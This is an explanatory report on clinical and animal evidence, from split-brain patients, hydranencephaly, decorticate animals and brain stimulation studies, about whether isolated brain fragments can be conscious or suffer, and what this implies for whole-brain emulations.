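Bekir and colleagues also tested B.T., who still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) explains that the surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because of a problem with a nearby artery. The researchers expected B.T. to combine what he saw on the left and right but not what he felt with his two hands, because the splenium mainly connects visual areas.

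He showed no sign of disconnection on any of their tests. He matched touches between his hands on all ten trials and named four of five objects placed in his left hand. Consistent with this, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found in brain scans that activity in many regions was still coordinated across the hemispheres in patients with some fibres left, while complete callosotomy widely disrupted it.

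The result fits animal experiments that Sperry described, in which a one-centimetre strand at the rear of the corpus callosum allowed the hemispheres to combine information they could not combine after a complete cut. But other people who kept only the splenium had some disconnection when doctors tested them within months of surgery. B.T. had about six years to recover before he was tested, and over that time the remaining fibres may have gradually come to carry many kinds of information.

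Connections below the cortex seem unable to do as much. The patients with complete cuts still had them, yet their hemispheres did not integrate information as B.T.'s did. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports the same conclusion from simulated cuts to the corpus callosum. However, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that a few networks, including one in the visual cortex, still span both hemispheres after complete callosotomy, and attributes this to pathways below the cortex.

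The number of severed connections is therefore a poor measure of how divided an emulation is. Two simulated hemispheres joined by a small fraction of the normal fibres might function as one system. But B.T.'s brain could probably reorganise itself, unlike a simulation with fixed connections. A small remnant of fibres might therefore do much less in an emulation unless the modellers also simulated years of learning.

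### When only one hemisphere works

Split-brain experiments have not settled whether each hemisphere is conscious while the other is also working. It is much clearer that one hemisphere can support consciousness on its own. After a hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove most or all of a hemisphere, many patients walk, talk and attend school. Hemispherotomy patients, such as the trilingual teenager in the Paris study, also function with one connected hemisphere.

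Surgeons have removed left hemispheres as well as right ones, so neither side seems indispensable. But these patients usually had one hemisphere damaged long before the operation, and the other may have taken over some of its functions, which children's brains are especially good at doing. Hemispherectomy therefore shows that one hemisphere can become sufficient for consciousness, but not that either half of a healthy adult brain would be sufficient immediately.

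The Wada test is better evidence on that point because the hemisphere that keeps working has no time to reorganise. Before epilepsy surgery, a doctor injects a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery that supplies most of one hemisphere. Within seconds, the opposite arm goes limp. The patient usually stays awake for the few minutes the drug lasts, while the doctor tests speech and memory. In most people, anaesthetising the left hemisphere stops speech, but many can still respond to simple requests or later recognise objects they saw during the test.

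The test also has limits. Some patients become drowsy or confused, and those who cannot speak cannot describe what the experience is like. The drug may also miss parts of the hemisphere that other arteries supply. The evidence best supports the conclusion that a hemisphere with a working arousal system can often sustain consciousness without the other hemisphere's cortex.

In both split-brain patients and people with a single hemisphere, the hemisphere still has a brainstem, a thalamus and a body. This evidence makes it plausible that a faithful emulation of one hemisphere with an arousal system could be conscious, provided that software can be conscious. People who live with one hemisphere can clearly feel pain and fear, so the lack of a second hemisphere should not rule out suffering in such an emulation.

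### How many subjects there are

Some philosophers take the single-hemisphere cases to show that everyone has two minds. Arthur Wigan argued this in 1844 because some people who had lost nearly a whole hemisphere still managed reasonably well. Roland Puccetti defended a similar view in the 1970s, after the split-brain experiments. He reasoned that if either hemisphere can support a mind without the other, each must have had its own mind all along, and surgery only reveals this.

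Even if each hemisphere can support a subject on its own, it does not follow that the two hemispheres support two subjects while they are connected. Schechter recalls that Gustav Fechner, in 1860, compared a divided brain to a worm that becomes two worms when cut in half. Each half can live alone, but there was only one worm before the cut.

Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two conscious perspectives and two thinkers but is one person. Neither thinker recognises the other or distinguishes itself from it, and the two deal with other people as a single agent. For questions about distress, the two perspectives matter more than the one person, because if each perspective can include pain, there may be two sufferers in one body.

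Tim Bayne, a co-author of the paper on islands of awareness, has proposed that consciousness switches between the hemispheres, so that only one is conscious at a time. Sperry's observations give this some support. He sometimes saw patients become so absorbed in a task for one hemisphere that the other seemed to stop contributing, and he wondered whether consciousness had moved entirely to the working side.

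But Sperry also saw the two hemispheres perform different tasks at once. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two visual fields, an advantage healthy people did not have. Someone who favours switching can answer that one of the two searches was unconscious. De Haan and colleagues similarly point out that healthy brains run many unconscious processes in parallel, and nobody infers extra minds from this.

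Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds, because their behavior is too unified in ordinary life for two minds and too divided in experiments for one. De Haan and colleagues mention the possibility of one and a half perspectives, which would make having a point of view a matter of degree. They also describe partial unity, in which two subjects share some experiences but not others. The shared experiences could plausibly include emotions, so two subjects who see different things might share a single fear.

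| View | Subjects after the corpus callosum is cut | Effect of the same cut in a conscious emulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wigan, Puccetti | Two, as before the cut | No new sufferer |
| Sperry | Two | The number rises |
| Schechter | Two, within one person | The number rises |
| Bayne | One, which switches sides | No increase at any moment |
| Pinto and colleagues | One, with divided perception | No increase |
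| Nagel | No whole number | No definite answer |

None of these views has decisive support. The evidence for two separate streams of perception is strong, especially soon after a complete cut, and two subjects would explain it simply. The main reason to doubt that there are two subjects is how unified the patients are in everyday life, but that unity may depend on things an emulation would not have.

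### Cutting an emulation in two

A modeller could reproduce a callosotomy in software by deleting the connections between two simulated hemispheres and leaving the brainstem and body model in place. The disputes about split-brain patients would then apply to the emulation with little change. Unlike a surgeon, a modeller could also give each hemisphere its own copy of the brainstem and run the two hemispheres on separate computers.

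In that case the hemispheres would share no arousal system that could spread fear between them, and no face or hand they could use to cue each other. Most of the reasons for counting a split-brain patient as one subject would disappear. If both models were conscious, there would very probably be two subjects, and one might be in distress while the other was not.

Dividing an emulation could also increase total distress without anyone feeling worse than before. Suppose an emulation is afraid when its operators pause it, divide it and restart both halves, each with its own brainstem. Each half would keep the memories and connections it had before the cut and might resume with the same fear, so there could be two frightened subjects instead of one. Running only one half would avoid this but would not make that half less afraid.

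## Children and animals without a cortex

Some children are born with a working arousal system but little or no cortex, and physiologists have produced the same condition in rats and cats. A disconnected hemisphere is the reverse case, since it has a cortex but no arousal system to wake it. These children and animals wake, sleep, cry out and recoil, so they offer far more behaviour to study than an isolated hemisphere does. Researchers disagree about whether they feel anything when they do so.

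### What hydranencephaly destroys and spares

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres disappear before birth, often after a stroke in the fetus. The body reabsorbs the dead tissue, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014) describes a membranous sac where the hemispheres should be. In hydrocephalus, a different and much milder condition, excess fluid squeezes the cortex without removing it.

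The loss of cortex is seldom complete. Merker (2007) explains in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that the damage mostly affects tissue supplied by the arteries to the front of the brain. Other arteries may keep some tissue alive at the back and underside of the brain, including patches of visual cortex and the base of the temporal lobes. Strips along the midline can also survive, as far forward as the frontal lobes. A scan shows that this tissue is present but not whether it works. It may have no connection to the thalamus, and pathologists sometimes find that it is mostly scar tissue.

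A newborn with hydranencephaly can seem healthy, and doctors sometimes discover the condition only when the baby misses milestones months later. Seizures, stiff muscles and lung problems often follow in the first year, and many children die. Others live much longer than doctors used to expect. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, plotted survival for 357 people with the diagnosis and found that a small, roughly constant fraction died in each age band. The oldest was still alive at 35.

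*Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly* (McAbee, Chan and Erde, 2000) reports that patients could survive for up to 19 years, even with a flat EEG. A flat EEG would suggest the deepest coma in a person with a whole brain, but in a child without a cortex it may only mean that the tissue that produces the signal is missing. The spectral exponent and the other EEG measures that researchers apply to isolated hemispheres therefore cannot show whether a brainstem is awake.

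### Four children examined at home

Doctors have usually assumed that children with hydranencephaly are in a vegetative state. Schiff (2005) describes patients in this state as seeming to wake and sleep but showing no evidence of awareness. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a 1994 statement by a task force of medical societies, lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system among the causes of the condition. Aleman and Merker object that the task force used hydranencephaly as an example without giving evidence that the children lack awareness.

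Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999), in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, described four children aged 5 to 17 who were born with little or no cortex. They saw the children at home with their families. The children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, turn towards events around them, and learn associations. They had some useful vision, preferred certain music, and showed emotional reactions that fitted the situation. Shewmon and his colleagues judged all four to be conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, writes that the children seemed capable of both joy and suffering.

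The paper's subtitle calls the developmental vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If doctors tell parents that a child can never be aware of anything, the child may get less of the attention that would bring out any abilities. The four children are enough to show that a doctor cannot infer a vegetative state from a scan alone. They cannot show how common such abilities are, especially if the researchers learned of them because they were unusually responsive.

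### What parents and carers report

To see more children, Merker joined an internet support group for families. He read over 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that contained useful observations. In October 2004, he spent a week with five of the families, mostly on visits to Disney World, and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. The children were between 10 months and 5 years old.

Merker saw children smile and laugh, and fuss, cry or arch their backs when they disliked something. Through play, a familiar adult could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys, and looked pleased when it worked.

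Aleman and Merker later analysed an online survey that 108 carers completed in 2006 and 2007. Most of its 408 questions dealt with practical care, but 106 concerned behaviour that might bear on consciousness.

| Question about the child | Answered yes | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feels pain | 96% | 92 |
| Cries | 91% | 99 |
| Smiles | 89% | 95 |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% | 91 |
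| Shows fear or dislike | 67% | 93 |
| Gets mad or has tantrums | 41% | 92 |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt | 9% | 90 |

In the survey, 70 of 85 written answers about how the child showed pain mentioned crying, screaming or whimpering. Many children also seemed uneasy with strangers. One carer wrote that the child either screamed when strangers touched her or turned inwards as if asleep. But most carers who described their child's general mood chose "happy" (58 of 98), while 25 chose "quiet", 13 chose "irritable" and two could not tell.

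Parents may see more in a child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that the carers often answered no to questions where a yes would have been easy and welcome. About three quarters said that their child did not give hugs or kisses, and 87 per cent had never seen the child peer around an obstacle. They also rated their children's hearing far above their vision, which matches a usual pattern of damage that few parents would know.

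These answers make it unlikely that carers invented what they reported, but a carer who reports crying accurately can still be wrong about what it means. The sample may also be unrepresentative. All the carers volunteered through support forums with about 200 active families, and parents of unresponsive children may have been less likely to join. Aleman and Merker mention a woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution and did appear to be vegetative. They suspect that a lack of stimulation contributed, but more severe brain damage could also explain the difference.

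Carers have a clear advantage over visiting doctors because they spend more time with the child. *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, by the philosopher Piccinini, includes a letter from a grandmother who raised a child with the condition to the age of four. She objects that his sceptical reply to Merker "ignored reality". Years of daily contact should make her better at predicting the child's behaviour, but they do not give her access to the child's feelings.

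### Motives, targets and actions

In addition to citing behaviour, Merker argues that the upper brainstem is organised in the right way to produce experience. He uses "brainstem" more broadly than usual, to include the hypothalamus and nearby structures just above the midbrain.

The argument starts from a problem every moving animal faces. Food, shelter and mates are rarely in the same place, and an animal can usually do only one thing at a time, so it has to choose which need to meet, which object to approach or avoid, and which movement to make. Each choice depends on the others. The nearest water is not the best target for an animal that is more hungry than thirsty, and slightly more distant food may be better if the animal is already running towards it. Merker calls these linked choices the "selection triangle".

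A brain can choose more efficiently if it compares all three in a common format. Merker thinks this happens in and below the roof of the midbrain, where three kinds of signal meet:

- The superior colliculus, a layered structure that directs the eyes and head, combines maps of what the animal sees, hears and feels on its skin. These represent possible targets.
- The substantia nigra sends the colliculus information about possible actions from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain.
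- The hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in defence and pain, supply the motives.

Merker proposes that these signals form a simple model of a body moving through a world, centred on a point inside the head and biased by feelings. He thinks that being conscious, in the most basic sense, means having such a model. The cortex adds detail, such as recognisable objects and memories, but the model can exist without it.

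People seldom notice their breathing while the gases in their blood stay within normal limits, but they feel panic and suffocation when the levels become dangerous. According to Merker, the body can correct small deviations automatically, but a blocked airway requires the whole animal to act at once. The need for air therefore has to compete with every other motive, and it does so as a feeling. If he is right, some of the worst kinds of distress require very little intelligence.

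Merker builds on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who reviewed 750 epilepsy operations in 1954. Penfield's patients were under local anaesthetic and talked to him while he removed large pieces of their cortex, and none lost consciousness. He and Jasper concluded that the highest level of integration takes place below the cortex. But each patient still had most of their cortex, and Penfield and Jasper denied that the lower system could work independently of it. Merker goes further and claims that the lower system can be conscious without the cortex.

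### Is the midbrain enough?

The journal printed Merker's article with replies from other researchers. In one, Anton Coenen, a biological psychologist, accepted that the brainstem can produce wakefulness without a cortex but denied that it can produce experience. He compared the brainstem to an engine and the cortex and thalamus to the rest of the car. On this view, a child without a cortex is awake in the way that an engine can run outside a car. Coenen allowed that some of the children might have experiences, but he attributed these to surviving parts of the cortex and thalamus.

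Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry pointed out that damage to the superior colliculus mainly impairs an animal's ability to turn towards things. If the colliculus were central to consciousness, its loss should do much more. Merker anticipates this objection in his article, arguing that losing the top level of a layered system makes behaviour poorer without stopping it, as an army can keep fighting after losing its commander. This is possible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because neither severe nor mild effects of damage would count against it.

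Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward raised the case of blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they cannot see. The superior colliculus probably guides them, so it seems to process visual information that the person doesn't experience. A defender of Merker could answer that spoken reports depend on the intact cortex alone, as when split-brain patients deny feeling an object in the left hand. The colliculus might then support an experience that the person cannot report. But nobody has evidence of such an experience, and the simpler explanation is that vision in the midbrain is unconscious.

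Other critics thought Merker's definition of consciousness required too little. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, observes that neither the children nor rats without a cortex do anything that seems to require self-reflection. This objection matters little for distress, which does not depend on self-reflection. The more serious objection, from Coenen and others, is that the children may lack even simple feelings.

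### Could the surviving cortex explain the behaviour?

Merker argues that the children's surviving cortex is in the wrong place to explain their abilities. Visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly and auditory cortex hardly ever does, yet the children usually hear well and see badly. In the survey, 93 per cent of carers said that their child could hear, but only 31 per cent gave an unqualified yes when asked whether their child could see. Damage below the cortex explains this better, because the optic nerves are often damaged while the hearing pathways in the brainstem are intact.

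The reply works for hearing but not necessarily for feeling, because some of the tissue that can survive lies along the midline of the frontal lobes. In a separate commentary on Merker's article, the pain researcher Marshall Devor notes that activity in one midline area, the anterior cingulate cortex, tracks how unpleasant people say a pain is. Working tissue there might contribute to a child's distress, even if the child's hearing depends entirely on the brainstem.

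Merker's best counterexample is a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper studied and filmed in the 1920s. After her death, Gamper found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus had not been functional. Yet she had smiled as other babies do. Surviving cortex cannot explain her smile, though her brainstem could perhaps have produced it without any pleasure.

Collerton and Perry suggested that a more informative test would be whether children with more remaining cortex show more signs of consciousness. If they do not, the remaining cortex probably contributes little to consciousness. Aleman and Merker's survey could not answer this question because they had no details of each child's brain damage beyond the diagnosis.

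### Crying without feeling

In his reply to Merker, the psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt objected that a brainstem might produce crying, smiling and recoil as fixed patterns, without any experience. Devor is more sympathetic to Merker, since he thinks the experience of pain probably arises below the cortex. But he too accepts that an organised reaction to injury proves only that the nervous system has registered the injury and begun a suitable response.

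Doesburg and Ward use the box jellyfish, Merker's own example of an animal without consciousness, to illustrate the problem. It hunts, mates and steers around obstacles. If it can do all this without experience, responding to the world is not enough to show that a child is conscious. Merker would have to answer that the children also have the right kind of brain, one that brings motives, targets and actions together. The children's behaviour then supports his conclusion only for someone who already finds the selection triangle plausible.

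The children's reaction to injury is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all carers said that their child felt pain, but only 9 per cent had seen the child touch or turn to the place that hurt. The children may feel pain without being able to locate it. Many also have severe movement disorders that would prevent them from reaching a sore spot. Touching it would prove little, since even a frog without a brain can wipe an irritant off its skin.

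Merker gives more weight to absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds or longer and then resumes what they were doing. In the survey, 60 per cent of carers reported such episodes, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child is awake throughout, so consciousness must be what returns at the end. But an observer sees only responsiveness stop and restart, which could also happen if the seizure interrupted unconscious reactions. Coenen adds that recent work has found that the cortex plays a prominent part in starting absence seizures, so these children may not have the same kind. As of 2014, nobody had made physiological recordings of these episodes in children with hydranencephaly.

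*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, proposes looking for two phases of sleep, like REM and non-REM, as evidence of experience. This is a weak test because the brainstem contains the main circuits that generate REM sleep, so a child without a cortex could show both phases without ever dreaming. People also report experiences from non-REM sleep, so the difference between the phases is a poor marker of experience even in intact brains.

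These objections leave open whether the children feel anything, because the behaviour is compatible with both views. Doctors still have to decide how to treat a crying child. Merker reports that some doctors are surprised when parents ask for pain relief during invasive procedures. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* notes that, if he is right, doctors could no longer assume that such relief is unnecessary. Unneeded pain relief usually does far less harm than untreated pain, so it makes sense to give it even to a child who has only a modest chance of feeling anything.

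### Rage, taste and play in animals

Animal experiments can show which parts of the brain are necessary for behaviour that looks emotional, but they cannot settle whether a brainstem feels. In 1928, Philip Bard removed the cortex and much of the forebrain from cats. When the anaesthetic wore off, a light touch could set off apparent fury. The cats arched their backs, hissed, lashed their tails and clawed, and their hearts raced. The attacks were poorly aimed and usually ended soon after the provocation did. Physiologists called the behaviour "sham rage" because they assumed an animal without a cortex could not feel angry.

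Bard then varied the level of the cut. The fits continued when he removed everything in front of the rear half of the hypothalamus. When he cut behind the hypothalamus, the coordinated display disappeared, although a strong stimulus could still produce parts of it. A simulated brainstem that included the hypothalamus might therefore generate a complete rage response, while one that stopped at the midbrain would produce only parts of it.

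Reactions to taste need even less of the brain. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through rats' brains just above the superior colliculus, which separated the hypothalamus and everything in front of it from the brainstem. The rats no longer fed themselves and had to be fed by tube. They still licked and swallowed when a sweet solution entered their mouths, and gaped and shook their heads when it was bitter, much as intact rats do. They also accepted sugar more readily when they had gone without food.

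These reactions look like pleasure and disgust. Unlike intact rats, though, Grill and Norgren's rats did not learn to reject a new taste after it was followed by illness. They may still have felt disgust while tasting, because a feeling does not have to leave a memory. But the experiment shows that a brainstem can sort tastes into good and bad, and adjust the sorting to the body's needs, without learning from the result as intact animals usually do, which makes a facial reaction weaker evidence that something felt bad.

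Rats that have lost only the cortex can do much more. In 1994, Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth still showed rough-and-tumble play as juveniles. Merker lists other abilities that survive the operation. Once they recover, the rats groom, swim, climb and defend themselves, and someone who saw them in an ordinary cage might not notice anything wrong. They can mate, raise pups if they lost the cortex as newborns, and do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can learn to choose between two patterns in a maze.

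This is stronger evidence of feeling than a gape or a hiss, because the animals pursue goals over time and learn from the results. It also comes from a larger fragment, since a rat without a cortex usually keeps its basal ganglia, basal forebrain and hypothalamus. Merker acknowledges that some of the behaviour depends on structures above the midbrain. Together, the experiments make feeling more plausible in a fragment that contains everything below the cortex than in one that ends at the top of the midbrain.

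### Losing the cortex early or late

The children lost their cortex before birth, so their brainstems developed without it. Shewmon and his colleagues suggested that structures below the cortex had reorganised to take on some of its functions. If so, a brainstem copied from an ordinary adult would lack these adaptations, because it would have developed alongside a cortex.

Merker thinks the children's behaviour can be explained without any reorganisation, because the upper brainstem has the same function in everyone. Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, which seems to count against his view. He replies that such damage also disables parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex.

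In an experiment published in 1966, James Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of a cat's cortex, and the cat stopped responding to anything on the opposite side, as if it were blind there. He then damaged the superior colliculus on the uninjured side of the brain, and the cat began to turn towards moving objects in the blind area again. Losing the cortex had upset the balance between the two halves of the midbrain, and the second injury partly corrected it. The cat still could not tell patterns apart, and nobody knows whether it had any visual experience of the objects it turned towards.

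Aleman and Merker later came closer to Shewmon's position. They wrote that the brainstem alone may be able to support consciousness, "in particular" when it matures without ever receiving input from the cortex. This qualification matters for emulation because modellers who traced an adult brain and ran only the brainstem would be simulating a sudden, complete loss of the cortex, which is closer to an adult patient's condition than to the children's.

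An adult brainstem cut off in this way might still react strongly. Sprague's cats became unresponsive on one side, but Bard's reacted violently to a touch, which suggests that the missing forebrain had been inhibiting the response. The result probably depends on which connections the cut removes. Modellers could also change it unintentionally. Sprague restored a response with one more small cut, and in software, slightly weakening an inhibitory connection might be enough to do the same. If an emulated brainstem seemed unresponsive when first switched on, that would be weak evidence of how it would behave after its builders had tuned it.

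### An awake brainstem in software

Of the four kinds of fragment, the brainstem is the most likely to be aroused, because it contains many of the cells that keep a brain awake. Children without a cortex have periods of wakefulness and sleep, as did the isolated brainstems of Villablanca's kittens. An emulated brainstem would do the same only if its builders reproduced the arousal cells and their chemistry.

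Arousal alone does not imply distress. On Coenen's view, a simulated brainstem would be awake but feel nothing. Merker's view implies that it could have a basic form of consciousness, possibly including pain, fear and a feeling of suffocation, if the simulation included the hypothalamus and if software can be conscious at all. The evidence from children and animals does not show which view is right. It does make the brainstem a more serious candidate for distress than its size suggests, because the brainstem contains circuits for defence, pain and breathlessness, while a small patch of visual cortex has many neurons but none of these circuits.

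The way modellers replace the brainstem's missing inputs could make distress more likely. A living brainstem constantly receives signals about blood gases, the heart and injuries, and the nerve fibres that detect low oxygen or tissue damage signal it by firing faster. If modellers replaced all these inputs with the same strong background drive, the simulated brainstem would receive the signals of suffocation and injury for as long as the program ran. They could avoid this by giving each input the firing rate it has in a healthy, resting animal, or by connecting the brainstem to a simulated body that was breathing normally.

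## Brain stimulation and brain damage as guides to unpleasant feeling

Children without a cortex cannot say whether their cries express a feeling, but most adults can say what they feel when doctors pass current through a small part of their brain, or after they lose a part to disease or surgery. Their reports help identify which regions a fragment would need for any experience it had to be unpleasant.

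Most of the stimulation evidence comes from people with epilepsy who, like those in Russo's study, have electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Doctors pass a brief current between neighbouring contacts while the person is awake and can report any change. Careful teams also run sham trials, in which they only pretend to stimulate, and discard effects that people report during these trials or during a seizure.

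### Where a current hurts

Between 1928 and 1947, Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 people and found no cortical area devoted to pain. When they stimulated the occipital lobe, one patient described a star coming closer. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, Penfield also obtained responses from 82 points on the insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Most of these responses were stomach sensations, movements, or feelings such as tingling and warmth.

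Mazzola and colleagues (2012) later tested whether stimulating each lobe caused pain, using electrodes that reached the deeper folds. Only 60 of 4,160 stimulations (1.4 per cent) in 164 people hurt. Almost all the painful sites were in the posterior insula and the cortex next to it.

*Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, a more recent preprint by Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), maps the insula itself in finer detail. It reports on 342 pairs of neighbouring electrode contacts in 50 people. Stimulation caused pain, heat or both at 56 pairs, in 15 people, mostly in the upper part of the posterior insula. At eleven pairs, all in the front half of the insula, it evoked an emotion, usually anxiety, in five people. Stimulating the posterior insula never made anyone anxious, even when the pain was clearly unpleasant. Pain and anxiety can therefore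 start from different places within the insula, and a fragment could contain one of these places without the other.

*Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022) goes further, arguing that pain, unlike the other senses, may not depend on the cortex at all. It cites how rarely pain results from stimulating the cortex or occurs at the start of epileptic seizures, as well as the effects of damage to the cortex.

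Stimulation rarely causes pain, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a region can take part in a mental process even if stimulating it evokes nothing. Parvizi's team stimulated 93 sites at the front tip of the insula, and 81 of them produced no response. Yet neurons there became strongly active when people had to notice a rare target and hold back a mouse click. The current makes many neurons fire together 50 times a second, which only crudely imitates normal activity, and pain may need a pattern that the current cannot produce.

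### Fear and despair from small electrodes

Stimulation seldom evokes emotions either. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed about 10,000 electrode contacts in 500 people with epilepsy. Excluding responses linked to seizures, stimulation evoked an emotion at 85 contacts in 29 people. Of these contacts, 37 evoked happiness, 35 fear, seven depression and six anxiety. More than a third of the fear contacts were in the hippocampus and only one was in the amygdala, although these shares partly reflect where surgeons placed electrodes.

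The location of an electrode contact did not determine the emotion. Current in the left hippocampus made three people afraid, one happy and one depressed. One patient felt fear when the current went to the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces and objects by sight. The same patient also felt fear when the current went to the hippocampus, so stimulating the fusiform gyrus may have caused fear only by activating other regions. Liu and colleagues think the emotions they recorded came largely from changes in local networks.

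The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, is a more plausible source of fear. Nashold and colleagues (1969) reported intense fear when they stimulated the midbrain of awake patients, and stimulation there can also cause a sense of imminent death with the bodily signs of a panic attack. But surgeons also implant electrodes in the periaqueductal grey to relieve chronic pain, so current in the same region can reduce distress as well as cause it. The region's subdivisions organise different defensive reactions, which might explain part of the difference.

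Few people have had electrodes in the periaqueductal grey, and much of what researchers know about the region comes from animals. Klaassen (2026) describes an experiment with a single pain patient to test whether the human periaqueductal grey controls the slowing of the heart in anticipation of danger. Until then, causal evidence for this role had come only from animals. A change in heart rate also does not prove that a person is afraid.

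Brain stimulation can cause despair, a form of distress distinct from pain and simple fear. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Her doctors were testing each contact on her electrodes to find the best one for her symptoms. Within five seconds after they switched on the lowest contact on the left, her face showed profound sadness. She cried, said that she no longer wanted to live, and answered "no" when they asked if she was in pain. The despair lifted less than 90 seconds after the current stopped, and for the next few minutes she laughed and joked with the examiner.

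The team repeated the test on two later days without telling her whether the current was on. Real stimulation brought the despair back, and sham stimulation had no effect. The electrode contact that caused the despair was in the substantia nigra, in the midbrain. Contacts only 2 millimetres higher relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without changing her mood. None of the other 19 patients at the centre reacted as she did, so the effect may depend on an unusual electrode position or unusual anatomy.

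Eight months after surgery, the team scanned her brain during stimulation. Blood flow rose in the left orbitofrontal cortex (behind the forehead), the left amygdala and part of the thalamus. The current directly affected only a few cubic millimetres of tissue, and Bejjani and colleagues think it probably excited or blocked fibres in or passing through the substantia nigra. Her despair could therefore have arisen in the cortex, the midbrain or both.

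### Pain without unpleasantness

Brain damage can separate pain from its unpleasantness. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that Schilder and Stengel described in 1928, people feel a painful stimulus and recognise it as pain but are not distressed by it. Norman Geschwind suggested in 1965 that damage to the insula causes this by cutting the connection between the limbic system and an area that processes touch. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues found asymbolia in six people who had recently had a stroke in the insula on one side. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that the strokes often reached neighbouring areas and that no one has replicated the finding.

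Surgeons have tried to produce a similar separation in people with untreatable pain by destroying part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Many patients seemed less anxious about their pain, although they still felt it. Feinstein and colleagues consider most of these studies poorly controlled. In the only two that measured a patient's response to painful heat or cold after the operation, ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness went up.

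A stroke can also have the opposite effect. Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999) used a laser to stimulate the skin of a man whose stroke had damaged the cortical area for touch. He had lost the sensory side of pain, so he could not tell where it was or what it was like, but he could still find the stimulation unpleasant. A fragment might therefore have a vague bad feeling without the areas that normally give pain a location, provided it contained whatever makes a feeling bad.

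Evidence about the amygdala's role in pain is mixed. Epilepsy surgery had removed the amygdala on both sides of the brain of H.M., a patient with amnesia, and he did not find even the strongest heat used in testing painful. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* reports that researchers now attribute this to the missing amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues object that he may have had nerve damage outside the brain, which could have reduced his sensation.

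### A man who lost three regions and still suffered

Feinstein and colleagues tested the role of three brain regions together in a 55-year-old man they call Roger. When he was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and his entire amygdala, across both hemispheres. He had severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal.

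On four days, Roger put a hand into water at 33°C and then into circulating water at 0°C. A curtain hid the tank, and the researchers did not tell him which temperature to expect. On some days he rated how strong the pain was, and on others how unpleasant it was. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because he had amnesia.

In warm water, Roger's ratings stayed at or near zero. In cold water, they reached the maximum of 10 in three trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He withdrew his hand after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He also cried out, his heart rate rose, and a rater who did not know the water temperature saw normal facial expressions of pain. The healthy men were younger on average, and Roger's outbursts may reflect weak self-control as well as strong pain. But neither the age difference nor weak self-control explains why he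 consistently reported that the cold water was extremely unpleasant.

The team concludes that people can suffer from pain without these three regions, which may do more to regulate pain than to produce it. If so, removing them from an emulation as a precaution could make any distress worse. Damage to the posterior insula and neighbouring cortex can cause severe, lasting pain, which is another reason not to assume that a brain with less tissue suffers less.

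Roger's brainstem, thalamus and most of his touch-processing cortex had survived, along with some tissue next to the missing cingulate. The researchers tried to use fMRI to find which of these areas supported his pain, but he could not keep still while in pain. They suspect that his brain had reorganised in the decades since the infection, and argue that if other areas could take over, the lost regions were not necessary for pain. That is reasonable for a brain with many years to adapt. But an emulation with the same regions deleted is more like Roger's brain the day after the damage, and his tests do not show what he would have felt then.

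### From a connected brain to a fragment

Stimulating a brain region can trigger distress when the region is part of a working brain. This is not evidence that the region could produce distress alone, because the stimulation may cause distress only through its effects on other regions.

A recent preprint supports this concern. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 people. Stimulating about one site in eight evoked a complex bodily experience, such as a feeling of floating in space. Stimulating the cingulate could also produce a sense of foreboding, with changes in heart rate and sensations in the chest, although the people who felt this also felt able to face the challenge ahead.

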